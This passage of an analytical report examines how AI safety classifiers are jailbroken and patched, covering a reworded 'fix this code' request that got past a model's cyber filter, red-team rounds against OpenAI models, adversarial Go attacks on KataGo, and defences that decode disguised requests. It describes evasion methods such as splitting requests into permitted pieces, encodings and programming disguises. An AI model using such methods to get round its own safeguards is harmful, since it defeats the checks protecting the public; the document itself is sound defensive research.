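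The margin also limits what some jailbreaks can achieve. If a rewording slightly lowers the classifier's score for each request, only requests that were just above the threshold fall below it. With a wide margin, nearly all of these are harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past the margin but unblocks only some specific harmful behaviour, which limits its use to an attacker. The most serious category is the universal jailbreak. On 30 June, Anthropic classed all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as minor, including Amazon's, and said that nobody had discovered a universal one.

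The drawback of a wide margin is that people can disagree about what a breach means. Amazon's researchers had obtained something the safeguards were supposed to block, but Anthropic could correctly reply that it had blocked this kind of request only as a precaution. An outsider who sees a request refused, then answered when reworded, can't tell whether it was in the margin or beyond it.

### What the patch changed

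The new classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, so we can't infer how often the classifier would stop someone who used a different defensive task to find flaws. Anthropic says the model may still provide some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company gave no figure for the additional false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

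When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. An attacker who repeated Amazon's experiment after the patch could therefore probably have got much the same output from Opus 4.8. The patch matters mainly for harder flaws, which Fable 5 might find and Opus 4.8 might miss.

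Defenders also lose the most when the flaws are hard. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She adds that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos, so they must use the weaker model whenever the classifier misfires.

### How the arguments hold up

The directive gave no details of the security concern, and much of what is known about the government's reasoning comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. One official said the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger was the model itself, and Amazon's report mattered because it showed that people could get past the filter.

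The underlying model was powerful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, reports a test in which models try to exploit known flaws in an old version of Firefox. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. If an ordinary phrase could get past Fable 5's filter, officials had some reason to worry that other phrases would give users access to more of this ability.

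However, Amazon's technique mostly relied on the model's ability to find flaws, where Mythos 5 had a much smaller advantage. In another test, on software from 228 open-source projects, Mythos 5 identified a vulnerability in 80.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Opus 5 was not yet available in June, so we can't infer from this comparison what attackers could have done without Fable 5 at the time. But the comparison suggests that Mythos 5 stands out mainly for its skill at exploiting flaws.

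There is also little sign so far of the harm the government feared. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. This is weak evidence, since Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of that period and the company can report only the misuse it detects.

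A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the controls if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. This is hard to check because we don't know how long Anthropic had to respond. Kahn notes that it's unclear when Amazon first contacted the company.

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but about 100 security professionals supported it in an open letter against the controls. They said that GPT-5.5, Kimi and other Claude models could review code in a similar way. Moussouris mentions that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that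 researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the patch and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Amazon's choice of code limits the comparison with weaker models. The researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and weaker models could find them too. So the experiment couldn't show whether the same request would get Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can, an ability Anthropic says it wants to keep from attackers. Anthropic made a good case that the reported results gave attackers nothing new, but it did not show that the technique would never do so.

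The company's broader objection is stronger. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so treating any such jailbreak as grounds for a recall would essentially halt all new releases. The rewording results in the previous section give no reason to doubt that every safeguard is vulnerable in this way.

Moussouris argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. If fixing it means stopping the technique in Amazon's report, the 99% figure is evidence against her first claim. The increase in false alarms supports her prediction that the model would become less useful to defenders, although without a published rate it's hard to say by how much.

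The best evidence for her view came on 1 September, when Anthropic began allowing all users to search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1. The new rules permitted Amazon's first request, which Fable 5 had refused, so nobody needed to get around the refusal by asking for a fix.

Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial software. Anthropic reasons that attackers often lack the source code and defenders usually have it. Because the rule depends on what users submit, they can't get around it just by rephrasing the request. But it is a rough guide to intent, since attackers can read open-source code as easily as anyone else. Amazon's researchers used open-source code.

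Fable 5.1 also blocks significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 did. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users (as well as 85% fewer on medical and biology questions). Anthropic attributes the improvement in defensive coding at least partly to its revised policy, so the drop in blocked tasks doesn't show that the classifier has become better at telling attackers from defenders.

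Fable 5.1's safeguards still interfere with some harmless work. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the model, which is more likely to block requests than Opus 5 is. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a footnote in Anthropic's results. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

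Attackers can still use the overlap between harmless and harmful requests. External testers of Fable 5.1 sometimes got material for an exploit by asking separately for fixes, tests and explanations that the rules allow, but they needed a second model to complete it.

The other way to separate the two groups is to find out who is asking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable keeps strong cybersecurity safeguards for the general public, while organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity can apply for Mythos through a recently expanded verification programme. Verification gives Anthropic information that no classifier could get from the words "fix this code", but it doesn't help defenders who never apply or don't qualify.

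### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, a system for rating jailbreaks that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

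Raters score the jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of distinct targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

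The scores in the following table are the author's own, not Anthropic's.

| Axis | Facts of the Amazon case | Author's score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker, widely available models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration | 0 |
| Breadth | The request worked on several vulnerabilities | Above 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | The prompt was simple, but the test scripts took several manual steps | Low to middle |
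| Discoverability | The prompt was three ordinary words, and the press printed them within days | Highest |
| Overall | Scoring stops at a capability gain of 0 | CJS-0 |

The result depends entirely on the first row. If someone showed that the same request exposes flaws that other models miss, the other three scores would start to count, and at least one of them is already at its maximum.

Raters measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects it. This makes sense as a measure of present danger, but a technique can get a low rating because the researchers who reported it happened to try it on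 easy flaws.

Raters can raise a rating above the calculated level but can't lower it. One possible reason to raise it is that the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. If Moussouris is right, asking a model to fix code fits that description. But raising the rating for that reason would mean treating one of the model's most useful defensive abilities as a defect.

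Anthropic used the four axes in September to describe its tests of Fable 5.1, for which it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. In late November it still called the scale an early draft. Even a finished scale might not have prevented the controls in June, because it measures what a particular jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, while the official who spoke to Axios was worried about how powerful the model itself was.

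## Retraining a filter on each newly found attack

Anthropic's classifier for the "fix this code" technique is an example of a patch, a safeguard trained to block an attack that somebody has reported. A developer who relies on patches accepts that the filter has gaps and tries to close each one before attackers can make much use of it. This works only if each patch blocks more than the exact attack that prompted it and new attacks become harder to find as patches accumulate.

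### The patch cycle

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed and tested this method in *Rapid Response*. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, noted that others had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. They suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly, instead of aiming for a filter that resists every attack.

The cycle begins when somebody finds an attack. The finder may be a hired tester, a member of the public seeking a bug bounty, or the developer's monitoring team. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer afterwards, even if no filter caught it. This is realistic, because a thorough check may be too slow or expensive to run before the user sees an answer but still practical to run on the logs.

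The developer then confirms the attack by repeating it and comparing the answer with the original harmful request. For attacks on long tasks, it also matters whether the model still works well under the jailbreak. OpenAI checked this for the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found against GPT-5.6 Sol. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance, so it was worth patching.

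A classifier trained on a single example would probably learn that example's wording, so the next step is to have a language model write variants, which Peng and colleagues call proliferation. They showed a model one successful jailbreak, asked it to summarise the strategy, and then had it apply the same strategy to a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts for each attack family across many kinds of harm, which makes it harder for the classifier to rely on the subject of the original.

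The developer mixes the variants with harmless requests and trains the filter again. (This step gives attackers an opening, because they can try to slip misleading examples into the training data.)

Before release, the developer tests the retrained filter for missed attacks and false alarms. The test attacks should include altered versions of the new attack, as well as old attacks that earlier patches blocked, because retraining may have undone those patches. Peng and colleagues adjusted the threshold after retraining so that the filter would refuse about as many harmless requests as before. Without that adjustment, a filter could seem to have learned the new attack when it had only become stricter about all requests.

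### What a filter learns from one example

Peng and colleagues tested the method on six attack families. For each family, they prepared one version for the defence to learn from and a variant that they withheld.

| Attack family | Version used for the patch | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| An attacking model refines the prompt until it works | Ordinary text | Adds misspellings, translated words and random characters |
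| The request is part of another task | Completing a table or a program | Completing a paragraph |
| The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | One conflicting instruction | A further conflicting instruction |
| The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | Fewer examples | More examples |
| The conversation escalates gradually | Ordinary text | Encoded text |
| The request is in code | Two simple codes | Morse code |

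They ran the attacks on GPT-4o and two smaller models, each with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as its input filter. The harmful requests in the tests differed from those in the examples.

Retraining the guard model worked best of the five ways to use the examples. After it was trained on one successful attack from each family, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the same versions of those attacks and by 93.6% on unseen variants. An attack that had worked half the time would then work 0.2% of the time in its original version and 3.2% of the time as a variant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 350 of them with the original for an even chance of success, but only 22 with the variant.

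In another of the five methods, a language model wrote text-matching patterns to block the known attacks. The patterns cut the success of the original attacks more than fifteenfold. On the variants, they lost much more of their effect than the retrained guard model did, as usually happens when a filter relies on a shortcut.

When the team retrained the guard model on copies of the single observed attack, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%. With the full set of generated variants, it was about 1.3%. Switching from the weakest to the strongest language model for writing the variants also helped, though less, reducing the success rate by roughly 40%.

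False alarms rose only slightly, but the test for them was easy. Its harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, with inappropriate content removed. That would have excluded many of the borderline requests that an overcautious filter wrongly flags. The retraining also used harmless requests from WildChat, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably improved the result. The past-tense study, which did use borderline requests, found a much larger increase.

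The larger limitation is that every unseen variant belonged to a family the filter had already been trained on, so the 93.6% doesn't measure how well the filter would handle a seventh family. The test was also static, because nobody designed the variants to beat the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a developer responds may design attacks around the response.

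They also explain when a fast patch is enough. The developer has to hear about the attack early, which is more likely if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use much the same techniques as those who aren't. Each failure also has to do limited damage. A cyberattack that needs hundreds of exchanges with the model gives the developer some time to notice and step in, but a patch would come too late if a single answer could cause a disaster.

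Large developers now routinely patch this way. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme and tests new models against the jailbreaks from all its earlier testing periods. But its fixes aren't limited to retraining. During the testing of GPT-5.6, it also revised the policies its safeguards enforce, so a successful fix at OpenAI isn't always evidence that retraining works.

### Patching a program that plays Go

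The board game Go allows a stricter test, because researchers can train a new attacker against each patched program and count how often the attacker wins. Two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. The best programs play far better than any human, but in 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by drawing it into a position with a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo doesn't recognise that the group is in danger until it is too late to save it.

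Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to repair this weakness. They chose Go because it avoids several difficulties that complicate tests of language models. The rules determine who won, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful. The attacker can only make legal moves, whereas a language model's user can type anything. A Go program has no harmless users to turn away, so it doesn't have to trade usefulness for safety. People can also easily understand the ring attack and teach a beginner to stop it, so the goal of the repair was clear. These conditions should make patching easier in Go than in language models.

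KataGo's developer had already started using the simplest defence in December 2022. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and the developer started a small share of those games from hand-made positions containing the ring attack. The patched program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the patched program, and the attacker won 92% of games with only a slight change of strategy. This extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

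The developer added positions from the newer attackers to KataGo's training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues responded with another attacker, which built a larger, longer ring. This attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched extremely deeply before each move.

Their second defence automated the contest over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo usually learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games. But the last round's attacker won 90% of games against the final KataGo, and 42% when KataGo searched very deeply.

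The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it analyses small neighbouring areas of the board and combines the results. Its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness.

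| Defence | Games won by the original attacker | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent at most | 90% |
| A different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The programs searched to different depths, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but the difference between the two columns is very large in every row. A developer who tested only against the original attacker would have concluded that all three defences worked.

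Nearly all of the new attackers used some form of the ring attack. The rings differed in size, position, and the stones inside them. These differences are subtle to a human player and don't make the attack any harder to stop. The patched programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule that a ring can be captured. One attacker instead found a way to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit. That attacker won 91% of games at a moderate search depth, after training with 6% as much computing power as KataGo had used.

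The patches still made attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained one attacker against the nine-round program without access to any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games when the program searched moderately, but only 4% when the program searched eight times as much, and further training didn't help. The original attacker had improved quickly against deeper search when playing the unpatched KataGo.

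Comparisons of computing power can favour either side, depending on what we count. That last attacker used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat. However, most of the program's share must have gone into learning Go in the first place, because within the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to block them. The defender is still at a disadvantage, because an attacker has to find only one attack that works.

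Safety filters should in some respects be harder to patch than Go programs, because language gives attackers many more options than a Go board and a filter's developer has to worry about false alarms. But the Go attackers could query a frozen copy of the program as often as they liked, whereas a company can limit requests, ban accounts and change its filter while somebody is still trying to break it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that defences that update during an attack may do better than the ones they tested.

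### OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, comes closer to a test of patching under real conditions. The work began in May 2025 with safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI, the institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer.

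In spring 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking and found a universal jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts over many turns. The work took about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

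OpenAI made its safeguards much stricter for GPT-5.6, released in July. It estimates that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on earlier models, and it admits that they get in the way of some harmless users. The institute tested the safeguards in several rounds before the release, and OpenAI improved them after each report. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently with no loss of skill.

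By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each of the jailbreaks the institute had reported. The institute still expected further testing to find similar ones. If the institute is right, the fixes, like the patches to KataGo, stop the reported attacks but not close variants of them.

The institute's testers had advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. They could read the guard model's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need much longer than a few hours. But a criminal who found the same jailbreak would not report it, so OpenAI could patch it only after noticing it in the logs.

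OpenAI got better results in its own testing, where the universal jailbreak that had left the model's skills almost intact on CyberGym initially got past the full set of safeguards on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI responded to it. Four private testing companies also spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6, and OpenAI mitigated everything they found before the release.

OpenAI retested older jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, released in September. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Systematic variations of established attacks also failed. Testing variations gives better evidence than retesting the originals alone, because variants defeated the patches in Go. But OpenAI also searched for new techniques and found further jailbreaks that got the model to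 help with exploits, which it then had to mitigate.

The four private companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. This result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.6, where they had found several problems, because the criteria had changed. An attack on GPT-5.6 counted as universal at the first stage if it produced forbidden output on multiple examples, whereas OpenAI judged jailbreaks of Astra by how much forbidden behaviour they unlocked and then by how far they impaired the model's work. The account of jailbreak testing in Astra's system card also doesn't include a round by the UK institute, which had broken GPT-5.6 every time.

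The AI Security Institute has since tested Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with the cyber safeguards switched off (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The tests therefore measure what an attacker could gain from a successful jailbreak, not whether the patches hold.

### Does patching converge?

Patching converges if new attacks eventually become so rare, or take so many resources to find, that few attackers succeed. Suppose, as a simple model, that 20 kinds of attack work against a filter, an attacker is equally likely to find any of them, and each patch removes one kind completely. The time needed to find a new attack is then inversely proportional to the number of kinds left. It doubles after 10 patches, quadruples after 15, and reaches 20 times the original after 19. If 1,000 kinds of attack work, the first 10 patches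 lengthen the search by only 1%.

So a developer could be making progress for some time before new attacks become noticeably harder to find. But if new attacks are still as easy to find after many patches, either a great many remain or the patches don't remove whole kinds of attack. In practice, searchers tend to find the easy attacks first, so the difficulty should rise sooner than in the model. A new AI model can also introduce new weaknesses and partly restart the process.

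The number of new attack families is a less reliable sign of convergence than the effort needed to find a new attack. In the Go experiments, new families were rare because the ring used by almost every attacker still worked with small changes, despite the patches. A developer who counts families should therefore also check that variants of the old ones fail.

By these measures, the Go patches did not converge. They made a program that searches deeply harder to beat, but after nine rounds a newly trained attacker could still win most of its games when the program searched less deeply.

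The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. The AI Security Institute needed about six hours to find a new jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6, so the time required didn't clearly rise despite much stricter safeguards. The comparison is rough, because testers learn from earlier rounds and may have had different access. Other tests suggest that jailbreaks are taking more effort. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, although the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

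Some attackers already face a substantial cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000, and costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. This is consistent with the institute's success with GPT-5.6, because its specialists had inside information about the safeguards. The $14,000 is a lower bound based on failed attacks, so an outsider using the same methods could pay far more, and someone with a better idea could pay less.

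The best sign that retraining converges is that Astra resists attacks it wasn't trained on. OpenAI trained it against prompts from attacker models, which amounts to retraining on many attacks at once before release. In the high-risk biology part of OpenAI's static test, where half of the prompts came from an attacker model not used in training, Astra refused 97.3% of prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. Astra also did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that adapt over several turns.

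Part of that improvement arises because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models. The final program in the Go experiments also beat all the attackers from previous rounds, but then lost to one trained specifically against it. The closest equivalent for Astra is OpenAI's search for new jailbreaks, which found some. Astra's system card estimates that one part of the automated testing used 200,000 GPU-hours, but it doesn't say how much effort each new jailbreak took, so we can't tell whether that effort is rising.

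To measure convergence properly, a developer would have to give testers the same access in every round and publish how long they took to find each new universal jailbreak. It would also have to publish the false alarm rate after each patch, to show that jailbreaks weren't taking longer to find merely because the filter was blocking more harmless work.

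## Whether hardening against one attack weakens a system against others

Attackers have repeatedly got past patched systems, sometimes within hours. The claim that patching one attack exposes a system to another can mean three different things, and only one of them gives a developer a reason to hesitate before patching.

### What "exposes" can mean

Suppose a developer trains a filter to block role-play attacks, and attackers soon succeed with verse.

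Attackers may have moved to a weakness that was always there (relocation). Rewriting requests as verse produced harmful answers 40% of the time before the patch and still does, but attackers ignored it while role-play was easier. In that case, the patch blocked role-play without weakening the system against other attacks.

The patch may also have failed to carry over to other attacks (non-transfer). The developer hoped that a filter trained on one disguise would recognise others, but verse still works 40% of the time. The Go patches also failed to transfer when attackers changed the ring slightly. A patch can show both non-transfer and relocation, because relocation describes what attackers do rather than what the filter has learned.

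Or the patch may have raised verse's success rate from 40% to 55% (worsening). This could happen if the retrained filter gave more weight to signs of role-play and less to everything else. Only worsening is a trade-off, in which the developer has to weigh the patch's gains against its losses.

To distinguish worsening from non-transfer, a tester has to run the same verse attacks on the same requests, with the same judge, before and after the patch, because the success rate after the patch is not enough on its own. If the rate rises, the patch has made the system more vulnerable to verse. If it doesn't change, the patch's protection hasn't transferred to verse, and the developer can look for relocation in the logs, which record the attacks people use.

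The comparison can still mislead. With 100 requests, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a small rise could be due to chance. An attacker who developed the verse against the patched filter will do better against that filter than against the old one. A change in the false alarm rate can also hide a weakness that would reappear at the old threshold.

R2D2 did worst of all in the past-tense study. Without knowing how the same model did before its training against gibberish attacks, we can't say whether that training made it worse or just didn't help.

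### A case where no classifier can resist both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that the trade-off between robustness to different attacks is sometimes unavoidable. They study image classifiers, which an attacker can often fool by changing a picture so slightly that people would still give it the same label. They compare an attacker who may change every pixel, but each only a little (an ℓ∞ limit), with one who may concentrate the changes on a few pixels, as long as they add up to no more than a fixed total (an ℓ1 limit).

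Their proof uses invented data with two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has d + 1 features:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d: each from a bell curve with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d

The feature x₀ strongly predicts the class. Each of the other features barely predicts it alone, but together they are reliable. If α is 2 and d is 10,000, η is only 0.02, yet the sign of the sum of the 10,000 weak features gives the right class about 98% of the time.

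An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.04 in this example, can move the average of the weak features from yη to −yη. The weak features then indicate the wrong class, while x₀ has hardly changed. A classifier can resist this attack by relying on x₀.

The attacker limited to a fixed total change can use 2 units to turn x₀ from +1 to −1. Changing the weak features by a total of 2 units would barely matter, because their sum is typically about 200 away from zero. A classifier can therefore resist this attack by ignoring x₀ and relying on the weak features.

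A classifier that uses both kinds of feature still can't resist both attacks. After the attack on the weak features, an example of class +1 has an x₀ that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An example of class −1 shows the same pattern after the attack on x₀. The two examples come from the same distribution but belong to opposite classes, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

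Write p₊₋ for the chance that the classifier answers +1 when x₀ points to +1 and the weak features to −1, and p₋₊ for the chance that it answers +1 in the reverse case. Its accuracy is then

½(1 + p₊₋ − p₋₊) when the attacker shifts the weak features, and

½(1 + p₋₊ − p₊₋) when the attacker flips x₀.

These add up to exactly 1. A classifier that is right 90% of the time under one attack is right at most 10% of the time under the other, and its average across the two is no better than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh prove a limit that is nearly as strict for small shifts combined with rotating or moving the image.

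The proof assumes that no feature survives both attacks. If one did, a classifier could rely on it to resist both. Tramèr and Boneh say that their data are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that such weaknesses are inevitable in practice. The limit also matters only to a classifier that is already close to it, so one that fails against both attacks can still get better at resisting both.

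This happened on real images. Tramèr and Boneh used adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. The table shows the accuracy of four models on small photographs.

| Training | Unaltered images | Small changes to every pixel | Concentrated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against small changes | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% |
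| Against concentrated changes | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% |
| Against both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% |

Training against either attack also helped against the other. In the last row, the model trained against both attacks did about 5 and 4 points worse than the models trained against only one. Across the experiments, this gap was usually 5 to 10 points.

The difference was larger on handwritten digits, at 16 to 19 points, when the model had to resist three kinds of change at once. On these digits, training against small changes alone did not protect the model from concentrated changes. Its accuracy under them was 12.1%, compared with 12.4% for an ordinary model.

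Attackers can also mix methods. A model trained on photographs with small pixel changes and with rotations was right 65.7% of the time when the attacker could use either method, but 56.0% when the attacker could blend the two. Developers who train a filter on each attack family separately could face the same problem.

### Ignoring changes that alter the right answer

Hardening an image classifier against one attack can actually weaken it against another, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains one way this happens. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when a small change to the input is meaningless, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when a small change alters the right answer. Changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a model trained to ignore changes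 of that size will still call it a 3.

The team built such images by taking a digit, finding the most similar image of a different digit, and moving the first towards the second within a fixed limit. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. In the test with the looser limit on changes to each pixel, the team kept the altered images in which people saw a different digit. An undefended model's labels matched people's on 51% of these images. For five models that other researchers had hardened against small changes, the match was only 8% to 27%. In further experiments, models trained to withstand larger changes did worse.

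One hardened model came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of the test images, no change within the limit could alter its answer. On 100 images that the team altered automatically, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model would keep its answer even when the answer should have changed.

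The underlying problem is how researchers measure the size of a change to an image. A measure works only if it places every image of the same digit as the original closer to the original than any image of a different digit. Counting changed pixels doesn't work, because changing a few pixels can turn one digit into another, while a slight rotation changes many pixels but leaves the digit the same. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that works is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify a new image by giving it the label of the closest labelled image.

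Those experiments tested only images, so applying the result to safety filters is an inference. To make a filter withstand rewording, a developer trains it to give the same verdict however the user phrases a harmful request. But some changes of wording change what the user is asking for. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, while a harmful request and its version in verse may share almost no words. A filter that learns to ignore too much of the wording will block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The past-tense repair fits this pattern, since it also made the model refuse more borderline harmless requests. By the same reasoning, a measure of similarity in meaning that was good enough to guide the training could already separate most harmful requests from harmless ones.

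### Decoding and paraphrasing a request before the filter reads it

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that hardening a language system can weaken it. The paper tested defences that translate a disguised request into plain language, using models that read both text and images. Its 11 attacks disguised 100 harmful requests, for example as formal logic, Base64, a programming task or text inside an image.

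One defence, SemanticSmooth, has a language model paraphrase each prompt several times, gets an answer to each version, and returns one that agrees with the majority. The other, which the team built, asks the target model to copy out any text in an image and then restate the whole request plainly. A guard model reads the restatement and decides whether the original request may pass. The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5-VL for five of the 11 attacks. The last row is for an attacker who can use whichever of the 11 works on each request.

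| Attack | No defence | SemanticSmooth | WildGuard alone | WildGuard with decoding | Llama Guard 3 alone | Llama Guard 3 with decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | 47% | 40% | 12% | 1% | 34% | 29% |
| Formal logic | 26% | 42% | 14% | 4% | 18% | 19% |
| Base64 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Programming task | 59% | 2% | 45% | 46% | 2% | 49% |
| Request scattered over an image grid | 34% | 51% | 35% | 31% | 36% | 31% |
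| Any of the 11 | 89% | 81% | 77% | 68% | 66% | 78% |

SemanticSmooth almost eliminated the programming attack, because a summary of the program can't be run. But according to Zhang and colleagues, it raised the success rates of the scattered-image and Base64 attacks by 18 and 10 percentage points (the rounded rates in the table give increases one point smaller). The success rate of the formal-logic attack rose by a similar amount.

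The team thinks the defence itself probably gives the attack more chances. It tries five phrasings, and if the attack works on most of them, it can return a harmful answer that the original prompt alone would not have produced. The reason may be simpler for Base64, because the target model can't decode it and a paraphraser that can would be decoding the harmful request for it.

The decoding defence did much better on most attacks. With WildGuard as the guard, it left nine of the 11 attack families with success rates in single digits. The programming attack's success rate did not change, because WildGuard had rarely recognised the attack.

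Decoding made Llama Guard 3 much less effective against this attack. The guard blocked 94% of harmful requests in their original programming form but only 21% after decoding, and the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 49%. The decoded restatement typically described a harmless request to write a function and left out the harmful words hidden in the program's data.

Llama Guard 3 seems to have treated the programming form itself as a sign of harm. It flagged 61% of harmless requests written in that form, compared with 10% of those in plain language. Decoding removed the code, and the guard then stopped fewer attacks. The attack still succeeded less often than with no defence (59%), so the damage is visible only when compared with the guard's earlier performance. ThinkGuard, another of the five guards tested, also got worse, with the attack's success rate rising from 25% to 52%.

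The team undid much of the damage by having the guard read both the restatement and the text before decoding, and block the request if it flagged either. With Llama Guard 3, the success rate of an attacker who can choose among all 11 attacks fell from 78% to 49%. A check that can only add blocks can't let through anything the system blocked before. Protection can get worse when a developer replaces what a filter reads, or retrains the filter, instead of adding a check.

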